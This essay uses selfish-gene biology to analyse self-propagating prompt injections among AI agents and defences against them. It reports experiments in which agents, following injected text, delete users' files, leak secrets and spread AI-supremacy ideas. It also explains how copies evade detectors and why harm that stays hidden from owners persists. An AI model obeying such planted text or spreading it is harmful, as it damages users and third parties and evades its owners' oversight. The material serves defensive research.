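The threshold for suppression is about k = 0.30. Above about k = 0.47, the distorter harms its hosts too much to spread even without a suppressor. In this example, suppressors therefore matter only for distorters that reduce their hosts' number of offspring by 15% to 29%.

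Suppose the suppressor is active only in hosts that carry the distorter. Once the suppressor is common, suppression reduces the fitness of those hosts and the distorter gets no extra offspring, so it disappears. If the suppressor is always active, it reduces the fitness of every host, with or without the distorter, and the distorter can remain in the population without any effect.

The distorter can also evolve. A slightly stronger version replaces a weaker one if the extra transmission outweighs the extra harm. With the curves above, small mutations would take the distorter to about k = 0.30, just under the threshold. If suppression reduced fitness by 10% instead of 15%, the threshold would be near k = 0.23, and a distorter that was safe at k = 0.2 would evolve past it and die out. Scott and West think this is the usual outcome, since suppression often reduces fitness very little. One fruit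 fly suppressor, for example, destroys the distorter's RNA before the cell can make protein from it, which probably has almost no effect on the fly's fitness.

Even a suppressor that does the organism little harm first has to arise. If distorters appear one at a time, the share of time an organism suffers from one is the rate at which new distorters appear multiplied by the average wait for a suppressor. If the cabal has 4% of the genes, and the other 96% are as likely to mutate into suppressors as the cabal's genes are to mutate into distorters, that share is about 4%. The same calculation applies to agents, but they have no equivalent of that large majority to shorten the wait. If an instruction that gets past existing defences appeared every 30 days, and developers took five days to stop it, agents would be exposed a sixth of the time.

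### Suppressors in plants, flies and beetles

Flowering plants have a well-known conflict of this kind. Mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy, have a few genes of their own, and most plants pass these on through seeds but not pollen. A mitochondrial gene that stops a plant from making pollen is therefore passed on just as often, or more often if the plant makes more seeds as a result. Genes in the cell nucleus are normally passed on through pollen too, so they lose that route. In many species, nuclear genes called restorers turn pollen production back on. Breeders use both the mitochondrial genes and the restorers to produce hybrid seed in crops such as maize and rice. Crossing two varieties can separate a mitochondrial gene from its restorer, and plants without working pollen then appear among the descendants of plants that seemed normal.

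Scott and West report that biologists have found suppressors in most of the species that have a driving X chromosome. Wild populations of *Drosophila simulans* with stronger distortion also have stronger suppression, and experimental populations of two fruit fly species evolved suppressors when a driving X was present. An exception is the SR chromosome of *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, for which biologists have found no suppressor despite decades of searching.

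The largest recent survey, *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (Chang, Handler and colleagues, 2025), examines why Segregation Distorter makes up less than 10% of the relevant chromosomes in each wild population despite its strong bias. The researchers crossed flies carrying the distorter with 90 inbred strains from North Carolina. Without suppression, nearly all of a male's offspring inherit this version of the distorter. Two strains seemed to lack a Responder long enough for it to attack. Of the other 88, 74 (84%) brought the distorter's share of offspring below 90%, the study's threshold for suppression. The paper's abstract gives a lower count, 52 of 90 strains.

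Males with the distorter and one strong suppressor had an average of 225 offspring, compared with 104 for males with the distorter alone. The suppressor may have benefited the distorter as well as the males. Nearly all of the 104 offspring inherited the distorter, compared with roughly 55% of the 225, or about 124. Killing rival sperm therefore seems not to have increased the number of offspring that inherited the distorter, at least in these laboratory matings.

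This fits Scott and West's caveat that their theory excludes Segregation Distorter, because it gains by killing rival sperm rather than by changing a trait of the organism. Any loss of fertility hurts the distorter along with every other gene, so no cabal of genes benefits from the harm. The survey is good evidence that suppressors can be common where a distorter is damaging, but it doesn't test Scott and West's threshold.

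It also doesn't prove that the distorter caused the suppressors to spread. Chang and colleagues note that suppressors are common in a Texas population that lacks the distorter, and that changes to many different genes can weaken the distorter. Some of the resistance may have existed before the distorter, for unrelated reasons.

An element may also be absent from a population that has no defence against it. Cash, Robert and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of local population genetic background*, studied Medea-1, an element in flour beetles that kills a carrier mother's offspring if they don't inherit it. It is common in some parts of the United States and missing from others. The researchers introduced it into laboratory populations descended from beetles from two places without it, and found no sign of resistance. A genetic factor already known to be incompatible with Medea-1 did impair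 its spread in other populations. The most likely explanation for the gaps in its range is that it hasn't arrived there yet. Similarly, a company that has never had an outbreak among its agents can't conclude that they are resistant.

### Harmful payloads and refusal

In the tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, harmful payloads generally spread less well than harmless ones, but the difference depended on the model. In the programming team, the text promoting AI welfare infected agents running five of the six models tested, while the text promoting AI supremacy infected agents running three. The AI welfare text failed only with DeepSeek V3.2, which didn't write the idea to memory. The researchers attributed this mainly to the model's limited ability, since it did adopt AI supremacy.

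They tested two models in most detail:

| Payload | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for whales or AI welfare | Spread | Spread |
| Dominance of one country, or AI supremacy | Didn't spread | Spread |
| Advertising, labelling files, deleting files or running an unknown script | Spread | Spread |
| Sending out secrets | Didn't spread | Some success |

This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers developed the harmless beliefs on both models but the harmful ones only on Gemini, after every attempt on Haiku had failed. Still, harmfulness clearly wasn't the only thing that determined what Haiku passed on. It didn't promote a country's dominance, but it did pass on a text that led agents to delete a user's files, because it accepted the text's innocent explanation for the deletion.

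Infected agents also often did less damage than they were instructed to do. Some that took up the installation text read the script first and didn't run it as instructed. In the AI supremacy runs with Gemini, agents fairly often wrote files to preserve and spread the idea, but they sent commands to the cloud service that hosted them in only one of 20 runs.

Most of this looks like ordinary refusal training, in which developers teach a model to decline harmful requests. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that a harmful self-propagating text has to jailbreak each new host, meaning it must get the model to do something it was trained to refuse. Work to prevent jailbreaks therefore also hinders these texts, even if nobody had self-propagation in mind. The closest parallel in the fruit flies is the resistance in Texas, which is common even though the distorter is absent there.

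Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also rejected harmless texts that contained instructions to copy them, which refusal training doesn't explain. One Gemini agent said that a self-replicating mechanism was unsafe even if its current payload was benign. This resistance is closer to a suppressor, since it acts on the copying itself. The researchers suggest that Sonnet has learned to regard self-propagating ideas as generally harmful, but the experiments don't show whether its developer trained it to do so or whether it generalised from what it had learned about computer worms. Sonnet was still among the five models that took up AI welfare in the programming team, so its resistance was not complete.

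Both seem to be at work, but the effect of a payload's harm comes mostly from refusal. A suppressor gene spreads in response to the offspring that organisms actually lose, whereas a model refuses requests that look harmful. It may therefore accept a damaging request that comes with a good excuse and refuse a useful one that resembles an attack.

### What a defence costs

In Scott and West's model, the cost of suppression is a single number. For an agent's owner, it has at least three parts:

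- **False alarms:** the agent rejects legitimate messages, and someone has to check them.
- **Lost work:** the agent can no longer do something useful, such as save notes or write to colleagues.
- **Delay:** the agent waits for a filter, a second model or a person to approve an action.

The short warning that stopped nearly all spread in the chain experiments adds almost nothing to an agent's running costs, but it could cause false alarms. It told agents to refuse any request to do something and pass it on, which would include a team's rule for handover notes if each agent had to copy the rule into the next note. One agent that rejected a message because of the warning apologised in case the message had been a genuine test. Papadopoulos and colleagues didn't measure how often the warning made agents refuse legitimate requests, so we don't know whether the harm from false alarms is negligible.

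Whether a defence is worthwhile also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 messages a day, one in 10,000 contains a harmful instruction, and the damage from each takes the owner ten hours to repair. Without a defence, the owner loses an average of an hour a day. A filter that stops 90% of the attacks saves 54 minutes of that. If it also blocks 1% of ordinary messages and each takes three minutes to check, false alarms take up 30 minutes a day. If delays and lost work add another 15 minutes, the filter saves the owner only 9 minutes a day overall. If attacks were half as common, the filter would save 27 minutes a day but still take up 45, so the owner would be better off without it.

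The rule for suppressors therefore needs a further term when it is applied to agents. A defence pays for itself if:

cost of the defence < frequency of attacks × share it stops × harm per attack

A genetic suppressor that acts only when the distorter is present places no burden on its host once the distorter is gone, but a filter that checks every message is about as much of a burden when there are no attacks. If filters made self-propagating instructions rare, some owners would have good reason to turn their filters off, and the instructions could come back.

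Removing whatever an attack depends on can also be very harmful. Only two of the 90 fruit fly strains had apparently lost the Responder sequence that the distorter attacks, and Chang and colleagues think losing it may reduce a fly's fitness. An owner could similarly stop an instruction from spreading by taking away an agent's memory and its ability to send messages, but for many agents that would do more harm than the infection.

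### Who pays for it

The parliament of genes works because a suppressor shares an organism with the genes it protects, so both the burden and the benefit of the defence reach it through that organism's offspring. Agents with different owners do not share burdens and benefits in this way.

Suppose an owner loses one hour each time their agent is infected, an infected agent infects two others before its owner resets it, and a defence takes two hours of an owner's time for every infection it prevents. An owner who considers only their own agent will not adopt the defence, because they would spend two hours to save one. But preventing that infection also saves two other owners an hour each, assuming their agents wouldn't have caught the instruction elsewhere. The owners as a group should therefore want the defence, because it saves them at least three hours for every two spent.

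Owners have the least reason to pay for filters on outgoing messages, which protect only the recipients. An owner whose agent forwards an instruction but otherwise works normally may lose nothing. A company that runs every agent in a network does have a reason to pay for these filters, since it would otherwise bear the cost of the infections they prevent.

The developer pays for refusal training and users put up with the false refusals, but part of the benefit goes to people who use neither the model nor any agent, such as someone whose data an infected agent would have leaked. A developer that listens mainly to its users may therefore train too little resistance into its model, while one that fears blame for an outbreak may accept more false refusals than users would like.

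### Whether mild instructions last longest

If people defend against self-propagating instructions only when the harm justifies the effort, the instructions that remain should be mild. Biologists make a similar argument about parasites, called the virulence trade-off. A parasite that multiplies faster may infect more hosts per day but kill its host sooner. In 1950, Australia released the myxoma virus to control rabbits, and the original strain killed almost every rabbit it infected. Within a few years, somewhat less deadly strains had become more common, because rabbits that survived longer gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus.

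The formula for the reproduction number, R = k × p × D, where k is now the number of contacts per day, shows how this could work among agents. Assume a 10% chance of infection per contact, and suppose that owners notice busy agents sooner:

| Agents contacted per day | Days before the owner resets the host | R |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 |

With these invented numbers, the moderately active instruction spreads best. But the trade-off concerns harm caused by spreading, such as a flood of messages. A parasite damages its host largely by multiplying in it, whereas an instruction's payload can be separate from its copying. Deleting files, for example, doesn't help an instruction reach more agents, and it may make the owner notice sooner. An instruction should therefore do best with no harmful payload, unless the payload helps it spread.

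The drift in the belief texts gives this some support. In one chain, a text about AI supremacy became an instruction for agents to wait until humans gave them a purpose. The payload became milder, but agents' tendency to restate messages in a more acceptable form probably explains this better than selection against harm.

The action payloads are evidence against the prediction. The text that made agents delete a user's files lasted for 20 hops, and most of its surviving copies still matched the original. But these agents had no owners who might notice the missing files and reset the agents, so the damage couldn't reduce the number of copies. The experiment shows that a harmful payload can persist when nobody responds to it, but not whether it would persist in a real network, where owners might respond.

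Even with attentive owners, a delay between infection and harm would weaken the effect. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the payload ran only in later sessions, when the agent didn't recheck whether the saved text was legitimate. If an infected agent infects a new one every five days and the first damage appears after ten days, it has already passed the text to two others when its owner finds out. Natural selection is similarly weak against a gene that causes disease only after its carriers have had their children.

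An instruction can also do harm that stays hidden from the only person able to remove it. Suppose it makes an agent quietly send out a customer's details. The customer can't reset the agent, and the instruction would look mild to the person who can, because the agent may still do its ordinary work perfectly well. The theory therefore gives better grounds for expecting instructions to last when they cause that person little trouble than for expecting them to be harmless.

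Researchers could test this without a dangerous payload by using texts that slow an agent's work by different amounts, some immediately and others only after several sessions. Simulated owners would reset any agent whose work falls below a set standard. If a text's survival depends on how visible its harm is, the delayed texts should outlast the immediate ones even when both waste the same total amount of the agent's time.

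## Which defences work against instructions not seen before

An owner who decides that a defence is worth its cost also needs it to work on texts that nobody has seen yet. Defences against self-propagating instructions fall into three classes:

- Text-matching defences block texts that resemble ones somebody has already identified.
- Copy-recognising defences look for a request to copy something and pass it on, whatever the text is about.
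- Route-closing defences keep text out of places from which it could spread, whatever it says.

Only the text-matching defences need an example of an attack before they can work, but the other two classes rest on assumptions that a new attack could break.

### Filters that need an example

Fruit flies have a text-matching defence against transposable elements. Regions of their genome called piRNA clusters hold many fragments of elements from past invasions. In the cells that produce eggs and sperm, the fly makes RNA from these clusters and cuts it into pieces about 25 letters long. Proteins use the pieces to find and silence anything with a matching sequence. A new element matches nothing, so it can multiply freely. In the leading account, this continues until one of its copies lands in a cluster by chance. The fly then starts making small RNAs against the element, and mothers pass some of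 these RNAs on in their eggs.

The P element harms flies that lack this silencer. It entered *Drosophila melanogaster* from another fly species, probably around the middle of the twentieth century, and within a few decades wild populations almost everywhere had it. Laboratory strains collected earlier lack it. When a male with the P element mates with a female from one of these old strains, her eggs contain no small RNAs to silence it, so the element jumps in the offspring's reproductive cells and many of the offspring are sterile. If the mother has the P element instead, the offspring are mostly normal, because her eggs also contain the silencer.

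Filters for agents have similar weaknesses. A filter can't learn to match a text until somebody has identified it, and the text can keep spreading in the meantime. A company whose filter makes its agents ignore a text may also unknowingly send files containing it to a partner whose agents have no such filter, much as a healthy male fly passes on the P element.

Wu and colleagues tested existing detectors on the malicious tools in their library, including the new ones that agents had written by imitating the planted ones. A blocklist of the planted tools' names flagged none of the 275 copies, because the agents had chosen new names. Three other detectors read the tools themselves:

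| Detector | Planted tools caught | False alarms in the original library | Agents' copies caught | False alarms among agents' clean tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code scanner | 100% | 8% | 85% | 19% |
| Code scanner, after a small change to the malicious code | 25% | 8% | 7% | 19% |
| Safety classifier | 25% | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| Injection classifier | 100% | 47% | 11% | 43% |

The scanner relied heavily on one feature of the malicious code, so it stopped working well when the researchers changed that feature. The injection classifier flagged all eight planted tools but also flagged about 109 of the 232 harmless ones. Among the tools that agents wrote, it was about four times as likely to flag a clean tool as a malicious one.

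Wu and colleagues also tried a filter for the distinctive pattern in the planted tools. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it reduced the measured infection rate from 41.8% to zero, but the payload still contacted the researchers' test server in 49 tasks, compared with 62 without the filter. The filter apparently removed the pattern the researchers were counting but left most of the harm. When the researchers altered the planted tools, the infection rate rose to between 11.1% and 38.6%.

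A defence that inspects only what an attacker submits may keep a planted tool out of the library. But they also prove that if the tool gets in and an agent reads it, such a defence does not change how likely the agent is to copy it.

### Recognising the request to copy

The mould *Neurospora crassa* can defend its genome against transposable elements without a record of past invasions. Before meiosis, it detects long stretches of DNA that occur more than once and fills the copies with mutations. This works on new elements because they multiply by copying themselves. But the mould also damages its own duplicated genes, and as a result it has unusually few pairs of closely similar genes. This is probably a considerable disadvantage, because many other species get new genes by duplicating old ones.

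The short warning that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested also targets copying. They added a paragraph to the end of the agent's governing file, explaining that some agents had caught self-spreading ideas and telling the agent to refuse if anyone asked it to do something and pass it on. They used their first version without refining it, and it made agents almost completely immune to the action payloads.

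Many published defences have proved weaker under adaptive testing, in which researchers design attacks against a particular defence. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore tried to develop new texts that would overcome the warning, using agents that ran Claude Haiku 4.5. They tested more than 150 texts over 15 rounds, and none got beyond the first hop. Most failed to persuade even the first new agent. A few times, the agent carried out the action but refused to pass the text on. The best text for the cryptocurrency advertisement infected the first new agent about 5% of the time.

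The researchers think the warning works because it told agents to look for clear instructions to pass a text on, which their texts needed in order to spread. When those instructions were vague, agents soon stopped passing the text on. A new text could change its subject and the reason it gave for being passed on, but it would still have to include the instructions.

This is the best evidence so far that a defence can work on unseen texts, but it comes from one model and four payloads. The search could also have missed weak texts. The researchers' standard procedure gives each candidate only three meetings per hop, so a text with a 10% chance of infecting an agent would fail in all three about 73% of the time. That text could still spread if each host met 20 clean agents and later copies worked as well as the first. Papadopoulos and colleagues couldn't rule out that a more sophisticated text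 would evade the warning, though they expect small changes to the warning would usually stop it.

The warning is also unlikely to stop things that spread without a request, such as the cheats that agents copied in Vaid's experiments.

Wu and colleagues' defence for tool libraries, which they call a counter-prompt, is similar to the warning. Four lines in the system prompt tell the agent to distrust any demand inside a stored tool to reproduce part of the tool's code, and to refuse to copy that part. With the counter-prompt, agents on all six models wrote a new malicious tool in at most 1.8% of tasks, compared with at least 20.3% without it. The payload also never contacted the test server when the counter-prompt was in place. Results were similar on a second set of programming problems.

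They also tested five types of malware, tools aimed at particular kinds of task, and repeated rounds of copying. The rate stayed at or below 2.6% except in one case, where Devstral copied a malicious tool in one of 15 tasks (6.7%). With so few tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 30%, so this result is not good evidence of a particular weakness.

The counter-prompt still worked when the researchers reworded it, as long as it told agents to refuse. It also worked against tools they designed to get around it, where the rate was at most 1.3%. The same four lines worked on two other coding agents, OpenHands and Claude Code.

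Even an imperfect counter-prompt could stop the spread. Based on Wu and colleagues' figures for Qwen3-Coder-Next, the predicted reproduction number falls below 1 when agents copy fewer than about 6% of the malicious tools they retrieve. Their model tended to overpredict spread, so the real limit may be higher.

The counter-prompt also lowered agents' willingness to reuse harmless helper code by up to 11.7 percentage points. The researchers found no statistically significant drop in the share of tasks that agents completed, though they could have missed a small one. They call the defence "soft" because it depends on the model following it. Its protection is also less certain against a malicious tool that contains no demands, like the plain one that DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes copied.

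### Training against GPT-Red

A developer can also train a model to resist self-propagating instructions, so that owners don't have to add a warning. In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, an automated tester that sends a model a malicious prompt, observes the response and tries again. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it used for some of its largest post-training runs, and uses GPT-Red's attacks to train the models it releases. OpenAI credits this training with making GPT-5.6 Sol its most robust model against prompt injection up to that point.

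On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that this kind of testing had found self-replicating prompt injections. According to CBINEWS, which quotes the post at length, OpenAI found them in June while using GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. In the examples, agents in simulated environments copied an injection into emails, files or Slack messages. OpenAI had made self-copying one of the attacker's goals, so the experiments show that an automated tester can find such injections when given that goal, not that they arise on their own.

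The tests give little evidence of how far the texts would spread. In OpenAI's "multi-hop" example, the hops were steps in what a single agent read before it forwarded the message, not transmissions between agents. In the email and file examples, both the attacker and the target were versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small model. The Slack example used GPT-5.5 for both.

OpenAI now plans to include self-replication among the attacks used to train future models, and expects this to make them more robust. That is plausible, but depends on what the models learn. A model that learns to recognise requests to copy could resist texts unlike any it has seen, whereas one that learns only the features of GPT-Red's attacks would work more like a text-matching filter. OpenAI could check which of these a trained model has learned by testing it on self-propagating texts from a different source.

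CBINEWS raises the possibility that training could teach models to carry out such attacks less visibly. This is a greater concern if the training checks only what the model tells the user than if it checks every message and file the model produces.

On its prompt injection page, OpenAI describes training models to distinguish trusted from untrusted instructions, but still calls robustness to attacks a "hard, open problem". In *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, Cross (2026) reports that outside commentators also want companies to limit which agents can write to files and what agents can send out.

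### Closing a route

Most animals and plants inherit mitochondria from only one parent, usually the mother. This makes it hard for a selfish mitochondrion to spread, because mating doesn't bring it into lineages that lacked it. Baker's yeast inherits mitochondria from both parents, and some defective mitochondria that can't support normal growth take over nearly all the offspring when a cell carrying them mates with a healthy one.

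Inheriting mitochondria from only one parent limits the spread of new mitochondrial variants as well as old ones, but it leaves transmission through the mother open. Mitochondrial genes that stop plants from making pollen still spread through seeds, and bacteria that kill male embryos still spread through mothers. Closing one route therefore doesn't remove the conflict between selfish elements and their hosts, and it can change which of those elements do well.

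In an early defence from 2024, Lee and Tiwari had the software label text from other agents as such, so that the agent receiving it wouldn't mistake it for a user's request. The labels did little by themselves but considerably reduced the spread of instructions when combined with other safeguards. Instructions could still get through, because the model read the whole text and could ignore the label.

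A stricter way to separate instructions from data is to withhold untrusted text from any agent that can take important actions. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* proposes converting the text into restricted types of data, such as a number or a choice from a fixed list. A paragraph of instructions can't fit into a field that accepts only "urgent" or "not urgent". An attacker may still influence which option is chosen, but the next agent receives no instructions to copy. This approach doesn't suit the many tasks that need the original text, such as summarising a letter or answering a complaint.

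Owners can also stop agents from changing their own governing files. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, copies in ordinary files still spread, though less well than copies in governing files. Locking the governing files would therefore probably reduce the spread without stopping it. It would also prevent agents from updating their own instructions as they learned about their work.

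#### A library that agents can't publish to

Wu and colleagues propose what they call a signed quarantine gate to stop instructions from spreading through a tool library. The library has two levels. Agents can search only the upper level, where a human or automated curator has reviewed and digitally signed every tool. New tools written by agents go to the lower level. Even if an agent copies a malicious tool, no other agent can find the copy unless the curator approves it.

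If nobody can forge a signature, an agent will almost never retrieve an unapproved tool. This is proven for any model and any text. The gate can't undo a mistake by the curator, though. If the curator has already signed a planted tool, agents can keep reading it and copying its payload, but their copies don't infect later tasks, so the infection rate stays at whatever the original tool causes.

The proof also leaves the curator to recognise malicious copies, a problem that the detectors failed to solve. Wu and colleagues' model predicts a reproduction number of about 7.3 for copies by Qwen3-Coder-Next. If the curator approved one malicious copy in ten, the number would fall to about 0.7 and the copies would eventually die out. If the curator approved one in five, the number would be about 1.5 and the copies could still spread. The code scanner missed 15% of agents' copies before the researchers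 changed the malicious code and 93% afterwards, so a curator who relied on the scanner could easily approve too many.

The gate also removes much of the benefit of letting agents write their own tools. If they write 150 a week and each takes ten minutes to review, the curator would need 25 hours a week for reviews. Agents would also have to wait for tools that they could otherwise reuse immediately.

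#### Keeping stored text from returning

Zha and Wang built a defence to interrupt the sequence of saving outside text, reading it back and taking a risky action. Risky actions include sending messages, running commands and changing files that the software loads automatically. In an earlier test, the only permission settings that stopped a text from both lasting and spreading also stopped the agent from doing its normal work. They therefore let the agent keep its abilities and block particular sequences of actions:

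- **Governing files:** The agent can't change these while it is running. An administrator has to update them through a separate, trusted channel.
- **Notes for the current task:** The agent has temporary permission to write these, and can't use them to store permissions or commands for later.
- **Long-term memory:** The agent can suggest entries, but the software saves them in a separate store that it doesn't load. It accepts an entry into trusted memory only if the entry has an approved format, source and purpose, and an expiry date. Free-form instructions for the future don't qualify.
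- **Other files:** The software labels any file that outside text may have influenced. It won't load a labelled file into the agent's context while the agent can take risky actions. An ordinary program can still check the file and report something limited, such as an error code.
- **Emails, web pages and messages from other agents:** The agent can read and summarise these. Afterwards, the software blocks risky actions or asks for approval until it has cleared the agent's context or something outside the model has checked the text.

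Zha and Wang prove that no outside text can complete the dangerous sequence under these rules, however many agents or files it passes through. The restriction on reading applies to any text that returns through a file, and the restriction on acting applies to any text that arrives directly. The proof holds even if the model doesn't recognise an attack.

It requires the software to control every relevant read and every risky action, and to keep a file's labels when someone renames or moves it. The starting files must also be clean, and the model must not be able to remove a label itself. Ordinary agent systems may not meet these conditions. For instance, if an agent can run commands that access files directly, the operating system has to enforce the restrictions too.

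The researchers applied the defence to one of the three agent frameworks they had attacked. It blocked all the attacks they had demonstrated, and they report that agents continued to do ordinary work. They gave no success rates or measurements of delay, so it is hard to judge how much work the defence would add for users. It could add a lot for the owner of an email assistant, since almost every reply follows an email from somebody else. Approving 40 replies a day at 15 seconds each would take the owner ten minutes. The owner might also start approving replies without reading them, which the proof doesn't protect against.

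### Cures that spread between agents

In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents with the warning often persuaded infected agents to remove the text from their files. One infected agent replaced the text with a note about the attack and a rule to be sceptical of instructions in its own files. A warning can therefore also help agents that did not receive it, so it is more useful than its effect on a single agent suggests.

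Suppose an infected agent meets ten others before its owner resets it, and infects half of the unprotected ones. If protected agents only refuse the text, 80% of agents need the warning to bring the reproduction number down to 1. Suppose instead that protected agents also cure the infected agent in half of their meetings with it. If half of all agents have the warning, each meeting has a 25% chance of causing a new infection and a 25% chance of curing the infected agent. The infected agent then infects an average of 0.94 others, so protecting half of the agents is enough.

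The cure rate in this example is invented, since Papadopoulos and colleagues say only that cures happened in many cases. The calculation also doesn't require cured agents to cure others.

Cowpox, proposed in 2025, is a defence against infectious items such as the image in *Agent Smith*. A few agents would create and distribute a cure that spreads among the others, helping infected agents recover and making uninfected ones immune. The cure could reach agents whose owners never install a defence. But if agents pass it on because they follow instructions in its text, the cure is also a self-propagating instruction.

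Somebody tried this idea in 2003 by releasing Welchia, a worm written to remove another worm, Blaster, and install the Windows update that would keep it out. Welchia generated so much traffic while looking for new machines that it disrupted networks itself.

A cure that spreads between agents would also rely on them changing their files at a stranger's request, a habit owners should want to discourage. Attackers could disguise a harmful text as a cure. Agents that reword the cure might lose the useful part and keep the instruction to spread, as happened to several of the belief texts.

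A successful cure might also prevent its own replacement. If it installed a warning like the one in the experiments, agents would refuse the next self-spreading cure, even if it corrected a mistake in the first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro already reject harmless texts that contain instructions to copy them.

It would usually be safer for owners or developers to install the warning directly. They can then test, correct and remove it, and protected agents can still cure others when they meet. A spreading cure makes more sense if an outbreak has reached so many independently owned agents that nobody can update them all, but its makers would then have even less control over it.

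### What each defence assumes

Research on engineered gene drives helps explain why some defences last longer than others. Like VDE in yeast, a typical drive spreads by cutting the partner chromosome and getting itself copied into the gap. It cuts at a chosen sequence of about 20 DNA letters. Sometimes the cell instead rejoins the cut ends and changes a few letters in the process, and the drive can't cut the altered sequence. If the gene there still works and the drive is harmful, natural selection favours the resistant version.

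In a mosquito experiment published in 2017, resistance of this kind overtook a drive that had initially spread well. A drive reported the following year targeted part of a gene called *doublesex*. Females need this gene to develop normally, and the targeted part hardly varies between mosquitoes. The drive reached every mosquito in the cages within 7 to 11 generations, and the populations collapsed without developing effective resistance. Resistance evolved less easily when changes to the drive's target would seriously harm the mosquitoes.

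A defence for agents should rely on something that an attacker can't easily change. An attacker can easily change the wording of an instruction, but a clear request to copy it seems harder to give up, because the texts that Papadopoulos and colleagues developed stopped spreading without one. If ordinary software enforces a file permission, a text can't change that permission, though the text may still spread by another route.

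| Defence | Main assumption | With new wording | With a new carrier | With a new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklists and code scanners | New copies resemble known ones. | Often fail | Often fail | May fail if the model rewrites copies differently |
| Warning about self-spreading ideas | The text asks for copies and the model follows the warning. | Held in adaptive tests on one model | Tested on direct messages | Needs a new test |
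| Counter-prompt | A stored tool demands copying and the model follows the counter-prompt. | Held in adaptive tests | Designed for tool libraries | Worked on all six models tested |
| Training against GPT-Red's attacks | New attacks resemble those in training. | OpenAI expects it to help | Depends on the training | The developer must train and test again |
| Signed quarantine gate | Nobody forges a signature, and the curator catches most malicious tools. | Holds if the curator recognises the tool | Protects only the library | Holds |
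| Control of stored text | The software controls every relevant read and action and keeps its labels. | Holds | Holds if the software controls that carrier | Holds |

Defences that close routes assume the least about the text and the model, but the most about the surrounding software. They can fail when a developer adds a feature, such as a shared calendar that agents can write to, and forgets to put it under the same controls. A general warning might still help in that case, because the agent can recognise a request to copy text whether it appears in a calendar entry or a message.

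Defences from different classes are worth combining. If a warning and a route restriction each miss one text in ten, and their failures are independent, only one text in a hundred gets past both. Adding a warning to a model already trained against self-copying may help less, since both defences depend on the model recognising the same kind of request. An owner who switches to another model would have to test the warning again, but could leave the file permissions as they are.
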